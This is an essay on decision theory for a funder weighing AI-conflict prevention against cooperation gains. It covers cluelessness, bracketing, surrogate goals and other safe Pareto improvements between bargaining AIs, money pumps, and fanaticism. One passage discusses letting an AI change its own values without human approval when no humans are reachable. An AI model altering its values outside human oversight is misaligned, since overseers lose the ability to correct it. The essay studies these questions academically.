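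Maxmin expected utility and minimax regret always produce a ranking, which can hide how little the chooser knows. In the charity example, they give an answer that few people would accept. The lowest expected value is 6 for Make-A-Wish and −60 for the malaria charity, and the largest regrets are 9 and 66 respectively. Both rules therefore favour granting the wish over saving a child's life because of a speculative effect on resources.

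Unawareness makes the problem harder still, because some of the most important effects may be ones nobody has imagined. Manski points out that ordinary decision theory covers only possibilities the decision-maker can list. She could add a catch-all entry for everything else, but then she would have to say how likely it is and how good or bad it would be.

Even a small catch-all can outweigh the rest of the calculation. With a known 1% chance of conflict, prevention adds 4.4 points through the effects the funder has thought of. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that something she hasn't thought of determines the programme's effect instead, and that this effect could be anything from −100 to +100. The programme's total effect then ranges from about −6 to +14, so she no longer knows whether it does more good than harm.

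DiGiovanni thinks that people seem to be clueless about their long-term impact. Concentrating on the near term, where people can learn from feedback and from the record of similar projects, may reduce this cluelessness without removing it. In *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that many projects to help animals may have unclear effects even in the near term.

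Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, describes cluelessness without using sets of probabilities and still concludes that orthodox decision theory can't handle it. If Trammell is right, the funder would face this problem even if she agreed with Harsanyi that she can always assign a precise probability.

### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Most people would give to the malaria charity anyway, since saving a child's life is clearly good and nobody can tell how the donation will affect the distant future. *Bracketing Cluelessness* tries to turn this intuition into a rule. The chooser "brackets", or sets aside, the people for whom she can't tell which option is better, and chooses what is better for everyone else.

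In the simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, the chooser considers the people affected one at a time. In the charity example, malaria prevention is better for the child at risk of malaria, a wish is better for the sick child, and the effect on future people is unclear. The chooser sets the future people aside and compares the benefits to the two children, 10 and 1, so she gives to the malaria charity.

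Bottom-up bracketing can go badly wrong. Suppose nobody knows anything about whether an event will happen. Option A gives Ann 1 point either way, plus 10 to Ben if the event happens or 10 to Cora if it doesn't. Option B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 to Cora if the event happens or 20 to Ben if it doesn't. The total is 11 for A and 20 for B whether or not the event happens. But it is unclear which option is better for Ben, and likewise for Cora, so bottom-up bracketing sets both aside and picks A because it gives Ann 1 point.

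Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing, which uses the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. In this example, B is clearly better for all three people taken together, so the rule selects B. In the charity example, the largest such group is the two children, so the rule again selects the malaria charity. If several largest groups favour different options, the rule doesn't select any.

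Top-down bracketing can rank A below B, B below C, and C below A. Critics argue that someone with such a cyclic ranking would accept a series of trades that leaves her with less than she started with. Kollin and colleagues respond with a version for sequences of choices that avoids this. Another problem is that actions affect who is born, so a future person who exists under one option may have no clear counterpart under another. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing the world into regions of space and time instead of individuals.

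The debate is recent and unsettled. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that DiGiovanni had earlier been sympathetic to bracketing but had raised doubts about it.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes over trying to improve the far future. This is striking because three of the four authors, including Clifton and DiGiovanni, work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the fourth did part of the research there.

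Their conclusion doesn't necessarily rule out work on AI conflict. A war between AI systems within the next few decades could kill people who are alive now, and a funder who is confident that her programme would make such a war less likely can count the benefit to them. The argument from s-risks is much more vulnerable because it depends on suffering on a cosmic scale, nearly all of it in the distant future. Bracketing would set that suffering aside if nobody can tell whether the programme increases or reduces it. The funder would then have to compare prevention with the gains programme mainly by what each does for people in the near term.

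### Making conflict less harmful without changing the demands

Conflict researchers can also respond to cluelessness by looking for interventions whose value depends on as few hard judgements as possible. Their main candidate is safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which aim to reduce the harm from conflict while each party bargains as if the harm were unchanged, as in the simulated war between two countries.

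A surrogate goal works by redirecting threats. Suppose AI A expects AI B to threaten people whom A wants to protect. A builds a successor that also cares about something that doesn't matter to anyone else, such as keeping a particular meaningless file. The successor gives in to threats against the file as readily as to threats against the people, and threatening the file is slightly easier for B. B therefore threatens the file, since it can expect almost exactly the same concessions as before. If A's successor refuses and B carries out the threat, only the file is lost.

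If the successor took threats against the file less seriously than threats against people, B would go back to threatening people, but if it gave in more readily, B could extract more from it. DiGiovanni notes that A could also compensate B for the uncertainty of trying a new kind of threat by giving in to threats against the file even when they are much easier for B to carry out. A doesn't need to change its values, as long as B can trust it to respond as though it had.

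In another type of SPI, the parties agree on what to do if bargaining fails. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One insists on a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With a renegotiation clause, both make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then proposes that they fight for control without the device. Each AI's clause applies only if the other has one too. The fight would still be terrible, but better for both than setting off the device.

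DiGiovanni calls SPIs unusually robust for two reasons. First, the parties don't have to agree on what division is fair, which even very capable AIs might fail to do. Second, the proposals above leave each side's demands unchanged. An intervention that raised demands could make conflict more likely, and one that lowered them could leave an AI open to exploitation. SPIs avoid both risks, provided that the prospect of using one doesn't change what the parties demand.

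That proviso matters because people often take more risks when they are insured. An AI that expects any conflict to be mild might demand more, which would make conflict more frequent. In the worked example, the damage-limiting programme reduces the value lost when conflict replaces ordinary cooperation from 1,100 points to 700. It therefore does more good than harm unless it raises the chance of conflict by more than 57%, whether the baseline is 0.1% or 5%. If the funder is confident that the programme won't embolden the parties that much, she can judge it better than nothing even when she is very unsure about the probability of conflict.

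### What the parties need before they will agree

An SPI benefits everyone if everyone adopts it, but each party may still have reasons to refuse. The others might raise their demands once they know it will take part. A party that stays out might bargain more aggressively against those that join. The parties might also insist on different SPIs, which would recreate the bargaining problem the SPI was supposed to solve.

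DiGiovanni and his coauthors showed in 2024 that, under three conditions, all the parties would choose the same SPI, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. The parties must commit independently of one another, believe that a party that opts out won't punish those that take part, and be able to verify how the others' commitments would have responded to different commitments. These conditions are demanding for rivals, and DiGiovanni treats all three as open research questions, though he says unpublished work suggests that the core argument may not need independent commitments.

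He also considers how an AI could reassure its counterpart that taking part in an SPI won't lead to higher demands. It could make the same demands whether or not the counterpart takes part, a condition he calls participation independence. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the AI to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. An AI that demands 60% whatever the counterpart does meets the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of an SPI. The extra 10 percentage points could then cause a conflict with an AI that doesn't use SPIs.

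DiGiovanni expects AIs to use SPIs by default. The remaining danger is that AIs or people rule them out by mistake before anyone understands them. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developer could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

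A programme to promote SPIs achieves less if AIs would usually adopt them anyway. The damage-limiting programme adds 4 points at a 1% chance of conflict, but it would add only 1 point if three quarters of the conflicts it made milder would have been milder without it.

### How much robustness the funder gets

Whether this answers the problem of cluelessness depends on what "robust" means. DiGiovanni's note *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, November 2025) calls an intervention robust to the extent that the argument for it doesn't depend on unusually hard-to-estimate factors, including ways it could backfire that nobody has discovered.

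He calls an intervention outcome-robust if changing its target in the intended direction would be good, and implementation-robust if it changes the target that way without side effects that might outweigh the benefit. In his view, making it more likely that humans rather than misaligned AIs settle space is not outcome-robust, because both futures could vary so much that it is unclear which would be better. AI safety work might not be implementation-robust if it made AI companies complacent, or if it reduced one danger but made a war between great powers more likely.

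SPIs do fairly well on outcome, since it is hard to see how a fight with a doomsday device could be better than one without it. But an SPI is guaranteed to benefit only the parties to the bargain. Making conflict milder could harm people outside the bargain if it lets a party with harmful aims survive a conflict that would otherwise have destroyed it.

Implementation is the weaker point, because the funder doesn't implement an SPI herself. She pays for research, training data or advice to AI companies, and hopes that future AIs will bargain differently as a result. DiGiovanni acknowledges that such work could have large negative side effects, so the agenda concentrates on narrow failures of reasoning in AI models instead of trying to change how they bargain in general. DiGiovanni also asks companies only to keep SPIs possible where they can easily do so.

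The robustness of SPIs means a funder has fewer things to estimate, but it can't rule out effects that nobody has imagined. The Center on Long-Term Risk also treats the question as open. Its *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) lists when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risk as a research topic.

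## The case for plain expected value

Defenders of plain expected value think a bad outcome should count for exactly as much as its size and probability imply. A funder who agrees chooses the gains programme in the worked example, because it has the best average result. The defenders think the −1,000 in the table already accounts for how terrible conflict would be, and that a rule that gives it extra weight leads people to choices they can't defend.

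### The axioms behind the rule

The standard defence starts from four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between gambles. The philosopher Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that rationality requires all of them:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z.
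- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then X with a small enough risk of Z is still better than Y, and Z with a small enough chance of X is still worse than Y.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble that yields X with some probability and otherwise Z to one that yields Y with the same probability and otherwise Z.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone who meets conditions like these ranks gambles by their expected utility. That is, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average.

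Buchak's risk-weighted rule violates independence, the principle that a preference between X and Y should not change when each is combined with the same chance of Z. Z seems irrelevant to the choice because it is equally likely in both gambles. But under Buchak's rule, an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the other possible outcomes, and adding Z can change that ranking.

### How a cautious funder ends up paying for nothing

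A money pump is a series of offers that gets someone to pay for what she could have kept for free, even though she knows all the offers in advance. Gustafsson describes one that works against anyone who violates independence, and it is easy to build with the funder's numbers.

Suppose there is a 75% chance that governments will agree on a treaty that removes the danger of conflict. If they do, the future is worth +110 whichever programme the funder has supported. If they don't, the earlier worked example applies. The funder uses *r*(*p*) = *p*². She has given her money to the gains programme but can switch it to prevention if the treaty fails.

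1. If the treaty fails, she will face the original choice, in which prevention scores 86.8 and gains 84.0. She will switch.
2. Before anyone knows about the treaty, a plan to stay with gains scores −1,000 + 0.9975² × 1,106 + 0.75² × 4, or about 102.7. A plan to switch scores −1,000 + 0.9985² × 1,100 + 0.75² × 10, or about 102.3. So at this stage she would rather stay.
3. Someone offers to cancel her right to switch, for a fee that costs her 0.1 points however things turn out. If she refuses, she expects to switch, which is worth 102.3 to her now. If she pays, she gets 102.6, so she pays.

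She ends up with the gains programme but has paid a fee, which she could have avoided by declining the offer and then not switching. A funder who maximizes expected value prefers the gains programme both before and after the treaty fails, and so has no reason to pay.

Her ranking changes because the treaty moves ordinary cooperation into the worst quarter of cases. The weight on the gains programme's 6 extra points then rises from roughly their probability to about 1.75 times it, while the weight on conflict stays at about double its probability.

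(Gustafsson also builds a money pump against the preferences in Ellsberg's urn example, so a funder who follows maxmin expected utility isn't safe either. Someone who gives extreme suffering lexical priority is harder to exploit, because she violates continuity instead. Gustafsson's argument against her is only close to a money pump, and he allows that infinite differences in value might justify her behaviour.)

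### Buchak's reply and its price

Paying the fee is sensible for someone who knows she will switch. Gustafsson accepts a similar point about the first choice in his money pumps, but says he is arguing against the set of preferences that makes paying sensible.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, argues that people who follow her rule are rational over time as well as in a single choice. She had claimed that they could be either sophisticated or resolute. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it, as the funder does when she pays. A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and carries it out. The philosopher Rachael Briggs objected that sophisticated choice doesn't show that Buchak's choosers are rational, which leaves resolute choice as the more promising defence.

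A resolute funder keeps her money because she plans to stay with gains, declines the offer and doesn't switch. But when the treaty fails, she has to fund gains even though her own rule then ranks prevention first. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to act against what one prefers, all things considered, at the time of choice. If she instead changes her preferences to fit the plan, he takes that as a sign that her original preferences were at fault.

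Gustafsson's argument depends on the assumption that something that could have happened, but didn't, has no bearing on what to do now. A defender of resolute choice can reject that assumption and judge whole plans instead of single steps. But the funder would then be refusing to protect people from conflict because of a treaty that governments never made, and that would be hard to explain to those people. The reply also weakens the argument for prevention, since in this case a resolute funder with quite strong risk aversion pays for gains instead of prevention.

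Briggs also raised a more practical difficulty. Under Buchak's rule, the value of one part of a decision depends on the other risks the decision-maker faces, so a funder can't compare two grants while ignoring unrelated uncertainties. Buchak grants that her critics have exposed some drawbacks of her theory, but she thinks people can still simplify their decisions in natural ways.

### Choosing on behalf of many people

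The axioms rule out Buchak's rule but allow another kind of caution, because the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's result needn't match the values in the table. A funder could treat the fall from +100 to −1,000 as a loss of 1,500 instead of 1,100, put prevention first and still satisfy every axiom.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which he published in 1955, limits this freedom for someone who chooses on behalf of others. He assumed that each affected person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility and that the chooser's preferences do too. He also assumed that if everyone affected is indifferent between two gambles, so is the chooser. It follows that her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

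*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ.

The idea behind the proof is that expected utilities average. A coin flip between two outcomes gives each person the average of her utilities in those outcomes, and it must give the chooser the average of hers. By the indifference condition, the chooser's utility can depend only on the individual utilities. The only way for it to do so and still average correctly is to be a linear function of them. (The weights are positive if the chooser also follows any preference that some people have and nobody opposes. Making them equal takes a further assumption of impartiality and a way to compare one person's utility with another's.)

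Suppose everyone in the worked example shares the same fate, and the table gives each person's own utilities. Each person then prefers the gains programme (94.94) to prevention (93.4). If the funder adds her own caution and pays for prevention, she protects them from a risk they all want to take.

This argument is only against being more cautious than the people affected. A utility of −1,000 for conflict means that a person would accept up to about a 0.54% chance of it in return for raising the utility of ordinary cooperation from 100 to 106. If people would accept only a smaller chance, the table should give conflict a lower utility, and the funder should use that figure, so that the calculation counts people's caution once, in the utilities.

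The assumption about individual preferences is the easiest to dispute, because many people have the Allais preferences, which violate independence. If the people affected by AI conflict are cautious in Buchak's sense, the theorem doesn't apply to them, and a funder who respects their wishes might well choose prevention.

Fairness raises a different problem. Gustafsson discusses a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than hand it to one of them. If her utility is a weighted sum, flipping the coin can't be better than both of its possible outcomes. Gustafsson answers that getting a treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly. His answer seems right, and the objection matters less for a disaster that everyone shares.

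The theorem is least secure for the distant future because it assumes a fixed group of people, and conflict could change which people ever exist. Some philosophers also hold that we should default to caution when choosing for future people, whose attitudes to risk are unknown. Mogensen raises objections to this view in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*.

### Many small risks and one large one

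Resolute choice protects Buchak's chooser from the money pump, but it exposes her to another argument for expected value. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a bet on a coin flip, in which the colleague would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets, since he would then almost certainly come out ahead.

Buchak's rule seems to explain this well. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, applies it with *r*(*p*) = *p*² to a person who values each dollar equally. A single bet scores −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25, so he refuses it. A package of a hundred bets is worth about $4,005 to him, against an expected gain of $5,000, and the chance of losing money overall is below 0.5%. As the number of bets grows, the package's value per bet approaches the expected value of a single bet.

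Thoma objects that everyone faces many small risks, because people repeatedly choose how to invest, how to travel and where to eat. If a resolute person plans for all these choices together, as she should, she will treat each small risk almost exactly as she would if she maximized expected value. Buchak's rule would then no longer account for the everyday cases of risk aversion that made it attractive.

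Thoma points out that if a person considers her choices one at a time, the same risk function can justify taking every bet, refusing every bet or anything in between. Someone who replies that she may choose this way is therefore left with a function that no longer describes a steady attitude to risk and gives little guidance.

Thoma limits the conclusion to small stakes, and calls it speculation to extend it from repeated bets to a mix of different ones. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves a version of that extension. Buchak's rule will rank two options that differ in expected value the same way expected value does, if enough other risky choices follow and the risk function is continuous. But however many choices follow, the two rules will disagree about some choices with high enough stakes. Wilkinson's examples of rare, momentous decisions include Harry Truman's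 decision about using nuclear weapons against Japan. He thinks a moral theory's advice matters most in cases like these, so agreement about everyday choices is a poor reason to call two theories equivalent.

The funder's choice about catastrophic AI conflict, unlike a choice about lunch, is not one of many similar choices. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², she would put gains above prevention only if she made the same choice for somewhat more than a hundred civilizations whose fates were independent. She has only one, so if it suffers a catastrophic conflict, extra gains in other civilizations can't make up for the loss.

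The long-run argument still has some force, because a decision can also come with other uncertainty on the same scale. Wilkinson notes that enough background uncertainty pushes any plausible rule towards the option with the higher expected value. In the worked example, suppose that everything else about the future adds or subtracts a normally distributed amount that is independent of conflict. If its standard deviation is more than roughly 850 points, squared weights put gains first again. The future could easily be that uncertain. But much of this uncertainty does depend on conflict, since a war that destroyed civilization would also settle how most other things turned out, so the calculation probably overstates the argument's strength.

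For a single civilization, then, the case for expected value has to rest mainly on the axioms and Harsanyi's theorem, neither of which requires a choice to be repeated.

### Benefits forgone are losses too

Someone who dies of a disease that better cooperation would have cured has lost as much as someone who dies at the same age in a conflict. Cautious rules can obscure this by making it seem that prevention protects people while the gains programme only offers them extras.

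Each percentage point of conflict risk lowers expected value by 11 points, because conflict is 1,100 points worse than ordinary cooperation. The gains programme adds 5.94 points, as much as cutting the chance of conflict by 0.54 percentage points would. Prevention cuts it by 0.4 percentage points, so a funder who chooses prevention gives up 1.54 points of expected value, the same loss as if the chance of conflict rose by 0.14 percentage points.

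*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives a good account of the gains from cooperation that compete with conflict prevention for funding. It describes problems of cooperation as ones in which agents look for ways to improve their joint welfare, with examples ranging from driving on a highway to commerce, pandemic preparedness and peace. Some work on these problems would also make conflict less likely. A funder should count that benefit too, but the worked example leaves it out by assuming that the gains programme has no effect on conflict.

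### Why a flourishing future can matter more than an unlikely s-risk

DiGiovanni acknowledges that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. He says this limits the value of reducing them for anyone who expects a surviving civilization to be very good overall.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a flourishing future is worth +1,000, extinction 0 and an s-risk −1,000, and that extinction has a 10% chance and the s-risk 0.1%. If a tenth of the extinction risk is replaced by a chance of flourishing, expected value rises by 10 points. Doing the same for the s-risk adds 0.2. The two changes would be equally valuable if the s-risk were 99 times as bad as the flourishing future is good. Many people with suffering-focused views would accept a ratio like that, but a classical utilitarian would want evidence that the suffering would be that large.

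These figures don't account for cost. Few people work on s-risks, so the same money might remove a larger share of them. DiGiovanni also argues that people who are unsure about ethics have a reason to reduce s-risks, since most moral views hold that severe suffering is bad, even if they differ on what makes a future good. Others think moral uncertainty is a reason to put human survival first, so that later generations have time to work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that humans may lose control of the future in s-risk scenarios as well as through extinction, so keeping options open doesn't clearly favour work to prevent extinction.

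For catastrophic conflict in general the contrast is weaker than for s-risks, since a war that ended civilization would destroy the flourishing future too.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours preventing disasters

Someone who rejects giving extra weight to bad outcomes can still think governments spend far too little on avoiding them. Shulman and Thornley argue this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the methods that United States agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

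They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They propose a package of measures, including better vaccines, early detection of pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk for that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

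Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, that reduction lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, it saves 181,500 American lives on average. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a statistical life is $7 million, which puts the benefit at $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, the highest rate agencies use, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

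About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if future generations are given no weight. If it reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they regard as a better estimate, the benefits are more than five times the cost.

They contrast this with a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations existing. Such a policy would impose extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, for example, or hold back technologies that could cure diseases. They argue that voters would reject it, and that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

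By their reasoning, preventing AI conflict can be worth paying for without appealing to maximin, risk aversion or longtermism. On their most conservative figures, a $10 million programme would be worth funding if it had about a one in 65 million chance of averting a global catastrophe within the decade. One of the measures they recommend, keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, is directly relevant to conflict between states that use AI.

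But they don't estimate the chance of a bargaining failure between AI systems, or how much any programme would reduce it. Their sketch of the danger from AI is mostly about a misaligned system seizing control. The 0.1-point reduction is also a judgement about a whole package, so we can't simply assign part of it to research on bargaining.

Their method is also a poor guide to s-risks, since it measures deaths among people living now or soon. At a discount rate of 7%, a harm a hundred years away gets less than 1/800 of the weight of the same harm today. Someone who thinks that vast suffering in the distant future is the main reason to prevent AI conflict will have to argue for that separately.

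Passing a cost-benefit test doesn't show that preventing conflict should come first, either, because work on the gains from cooperation might pass by a wider margin. A government can pay for both, but a funder with one grant to make has to compare them.

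## Whether tiny probabilities of enormous harm deserve their full weight

Expected value gives reasonable results for a 1% risk of conflict, but strange ones when the probability is minute and the harm is enormous.

Suppose someone tells the funder about a far worse conflict than the one in the worked example, with so many victims that its value is −10^15 (minus a million billion). She gives it one chance in ten billion. Its expected harm is still 10^−10 × 10^15 = 100,000 points. If the prevention programme removes two fifths of this risk too, it adds another 40,000 points of expected value, which outweighs the gains programme's 6 extra points and everything else in the table. Prevention would still have the higher expected value if the chance of this conflict were one in 60 trillion.

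Real arguments for reducing existential risk can rely on tiny probabilities of enormous harm. *On two arguments for fanaticism* (Russell 2023) cites an estimate by Bostrom that cutting existential risk by one part in 10^24 would be better than directly saving 100,000 lives. Anyone who chose the risk reduction would almost certainly let those people die without preventing a catastrophe.

### Pascal's mugging

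Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Bostrom discussed in a 2009 paper, shows how someone could exploit a person who gives tiny probabilities of enormous harm their full weight. In a version with threats, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magical powers to make a great many people suffer. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion. If he threatens a thousand people, you can ignore him. But he can name a larger number, and at some point the expected harm outweighs the loss of your wallet.

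You might reply that a bigger threat is less believable. This protects you only if your belief shrinks at least as fast as the threat grows, so that a threat against ten times as many people is at most a tenth as likely to be true. Perhaps your belief should shrink that fast, but the rule of maximizing expected value doesn't guarantee that it will.

Nobody is threatening the funder, but her position is similar. If several research groups want her money, the one that describes the largest harm will usually win, and the evidence for its story will hardly matter. (An AI system that reasoned like this would also be easy to extort, which would encourage the threats that conflict researchers worry about.)

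In a footnote to *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann offers a partial defence by pointing out that wagers of this kind usually concern one specific disaster and overlook the unknown ways the future could go very badly. A funder who believes that the worst cases dominate can therefore look for work that helps across many scenarios rather than bet on a particular one.

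### Why fanaticism is hard to reject

Philosophers call the view behind these wagers fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it for goods as the view that, for any probability *ε* above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* so large that getting *V* with probability *ε* is better than getting *v* for certain. Negative fanaticism, the equivalent for harms, holds that for any certain loss and any probability above zero, there is a finite loss so large that accepting the certain loss is better than facing the larger one with that probability. Russell considers it natural, though not logically inevitable, to hold both views or neither. The funder's decision mainly involves the negative view, because she is choosing whether to give up 6 points to reduce a remote risk.

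Expected value implies both views if there is no limit to how good or bad outcomes can be. Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming expected value. He first questions how far to trust the intuition that fanaticism must be wrong, since people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk at all. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the intuition against fanaticism but give no positive reason to accept the view.

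Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give such a reason with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

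Any theory of how to evaluate such tickets has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism: a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any certain good.
- **Timidity**: at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity**: one ticket can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

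Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity to other philosophers. The funder has already faced one problem with it, which is that someone whose preferences run in a circle is open to a money pump.

The story also works for harms. Someone facing a certain year of misery could swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then swap that for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap seems to make things worse. If each one does, a certain year of misery is better than a minute chance of 10^50,000 years of it. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against being timid about harms. Someone might believe that extra years of happiness eventually add little, but further years of misery don't seem to become any less bad.

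Wilkinson admits that a person could refuse one of the trades, so he adds an argument about scale. He gives it for goods, but it also applies to losses. Suppose the funder won't accept a certain loss of 6 points to avoid a one-in-ten-billion risk, however large the harm. If she would accept a loss of 0.06 points to avoid a large enough harm at that probability, then multiplying every value by 100 reverses her choice, although the two decisions have the same structure. If she wouldn't accept any loss at all, there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that she considers an astronomical harm at the lower one no worse than a trivial harm at the higher one. Wilkinson finds either result harder to believe than fanaticism.

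### Distant galaxies

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timidity makes choices depend on events that nobody can influence. For harms, the argument starts by comparing a major risk, a chance *p* that *N* people suffer, with a minor risk, a far smaller chance *q* that far fewer people, *n*, suffer. The major risk is obviously worse.

Now suppose that *n* people in a distant galaxy will suffer in exactly those cases where the major risk would strike. Counting both places, the major risk means a chance *p* that *n* + *N* people suffer, and the minor risk means a chance *p* + *q* that *n* people suffer. Someone who is timid about harms must say, for some values of *p*, *q* and *n*, that the slightly lower probability makes up for any increase in the number of victims. The major risk then no longer counts as worse, even though the funder's choice makes no difference to the distant galaxy.

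Russell finds a contradiction in separability, the general principle behind this appealing argument. Separability says that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. He tests it with a lottery, W, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* flips, W creates 2^*n* happy lives. Two other lotteries, X and Y, also use a bonus coin.

| | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
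|---|---|---|
| W | 2^*n* | 2^*n* |
| X | 1 | 2 × 2^*n* − 1 |
| Y | 2 × 2^*n* − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2 × 2^*n* | 2 × 2^*n* |

W gives a half chance of 2 happy lives, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. X and Y each give a half chance of 1, a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 7, and so on, so W is better than either. By separability, having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there. But the two arrangements contain the same total number of lives however the coins land. Replacing happy lives with miserable ones produces the same contradiction, so the problem is no less serious for harms.

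Russell considers limiting separability to lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. The limited principle is consistent and still supports fanaticism. But the reason for believing in separability was that distant events seem irrelevant, and that reason applies equally to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. He also considers keeping separability and denying that lives in one galaxy can always make up for losses in another. Given some further assumptions, fanaticism is then false.

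Russell finds the same instability in another of Wilkinson's arguments, which appeals to uncertainty about the ancient Indus Valley. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to judge a gamble better than a sure thing while she is unsure how well life went there, even though she knows she would withdraw that judgement whatever she learned, which looks irrational. Wilkinson already assumes that outcomes can be extremely good or extremely bad, so this argument too has a parallel version for harms. But Russell shows that a general ban on such reversals is itself inconsistent with fanaticism.

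Russell concludes that "All of the consistent views that emerge are very strange," and doesn't claim that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson replies in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises of the argument from distant events are still defensible. Given this dispute, the funder can reasonably treat her intuitions about distant galaxies as weaker evidence for fanaticism than they first seemed.

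### What fanaticism costs

Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must give up one of two very plausible principles. The first is that an option whose result is always at least as good as another's is at least as good overall. The second is that an option that is better than every possible result of a gamble is better than the gamble. If she keeps the first, she can construct a gamble that is better than each of its possible results. When the results are harms, the gamble is worse than each of them, so she should be willing to accept any one of them for certain rather than find out which one she gets.

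Infinite outcomes raise a further problem. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good is better than any certain good, the same chance of an infinite good must be too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilization that is almost sure infinite value is impossible. Because its doubt never quite disappears, it keeps spending its resources on research into infinite value instead of building a wonderful but finite society. A civilization that was fanatical about harms could likewise sacrifice everyone's welfare to make an almost impossible danger of infinite suffering slightly less likely.

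Doubting fanaticism may not be enough for the funder to avoid all this. Suppose she handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, and prefers one option to another whenever some moral theory she takes seriously ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. By Harsanyi's theorem, her utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If even one theory sets no limit on how bad things can be, the sum has no limit either, and she is fanatical about harms however little she believes that theory. Beckstead and Thomas note that this could equally be an objection to handling moral uncertainty this way.

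### Ignoring very small probabilities

The most direct way to avoid giving tiny probabilities their full weight is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently.

Smith argues that people have limited time and can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a rule for making decisions has to tolerate small errors. Everyone may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, so they should also be allowed to ignore one whose probability is almost zero. Wilkinson answers that the rule "ignore anything below *ε*" would need the same tolerance. People could then ignore anything below 2*ε*, then 3*ε*, and eventually everything. (Smith himself prefers a version in which the threshold varies between decisions, and that version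 is compatible with fanaticism.)

Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well over a very long series of gambles, but people live only once, and nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-ten-billion gamble to succeed. Wilkinson grants that this is plausible for someone planning her own life. He thinks it is weaker in ethics, because many people make separate decisions that affect the world, and across all those decisions even very long shots will sometimes succeed. Wilkinson's reply, like the earlier long-run argument for expected value, suits ordinary charity better than catastrophic AI conflict.

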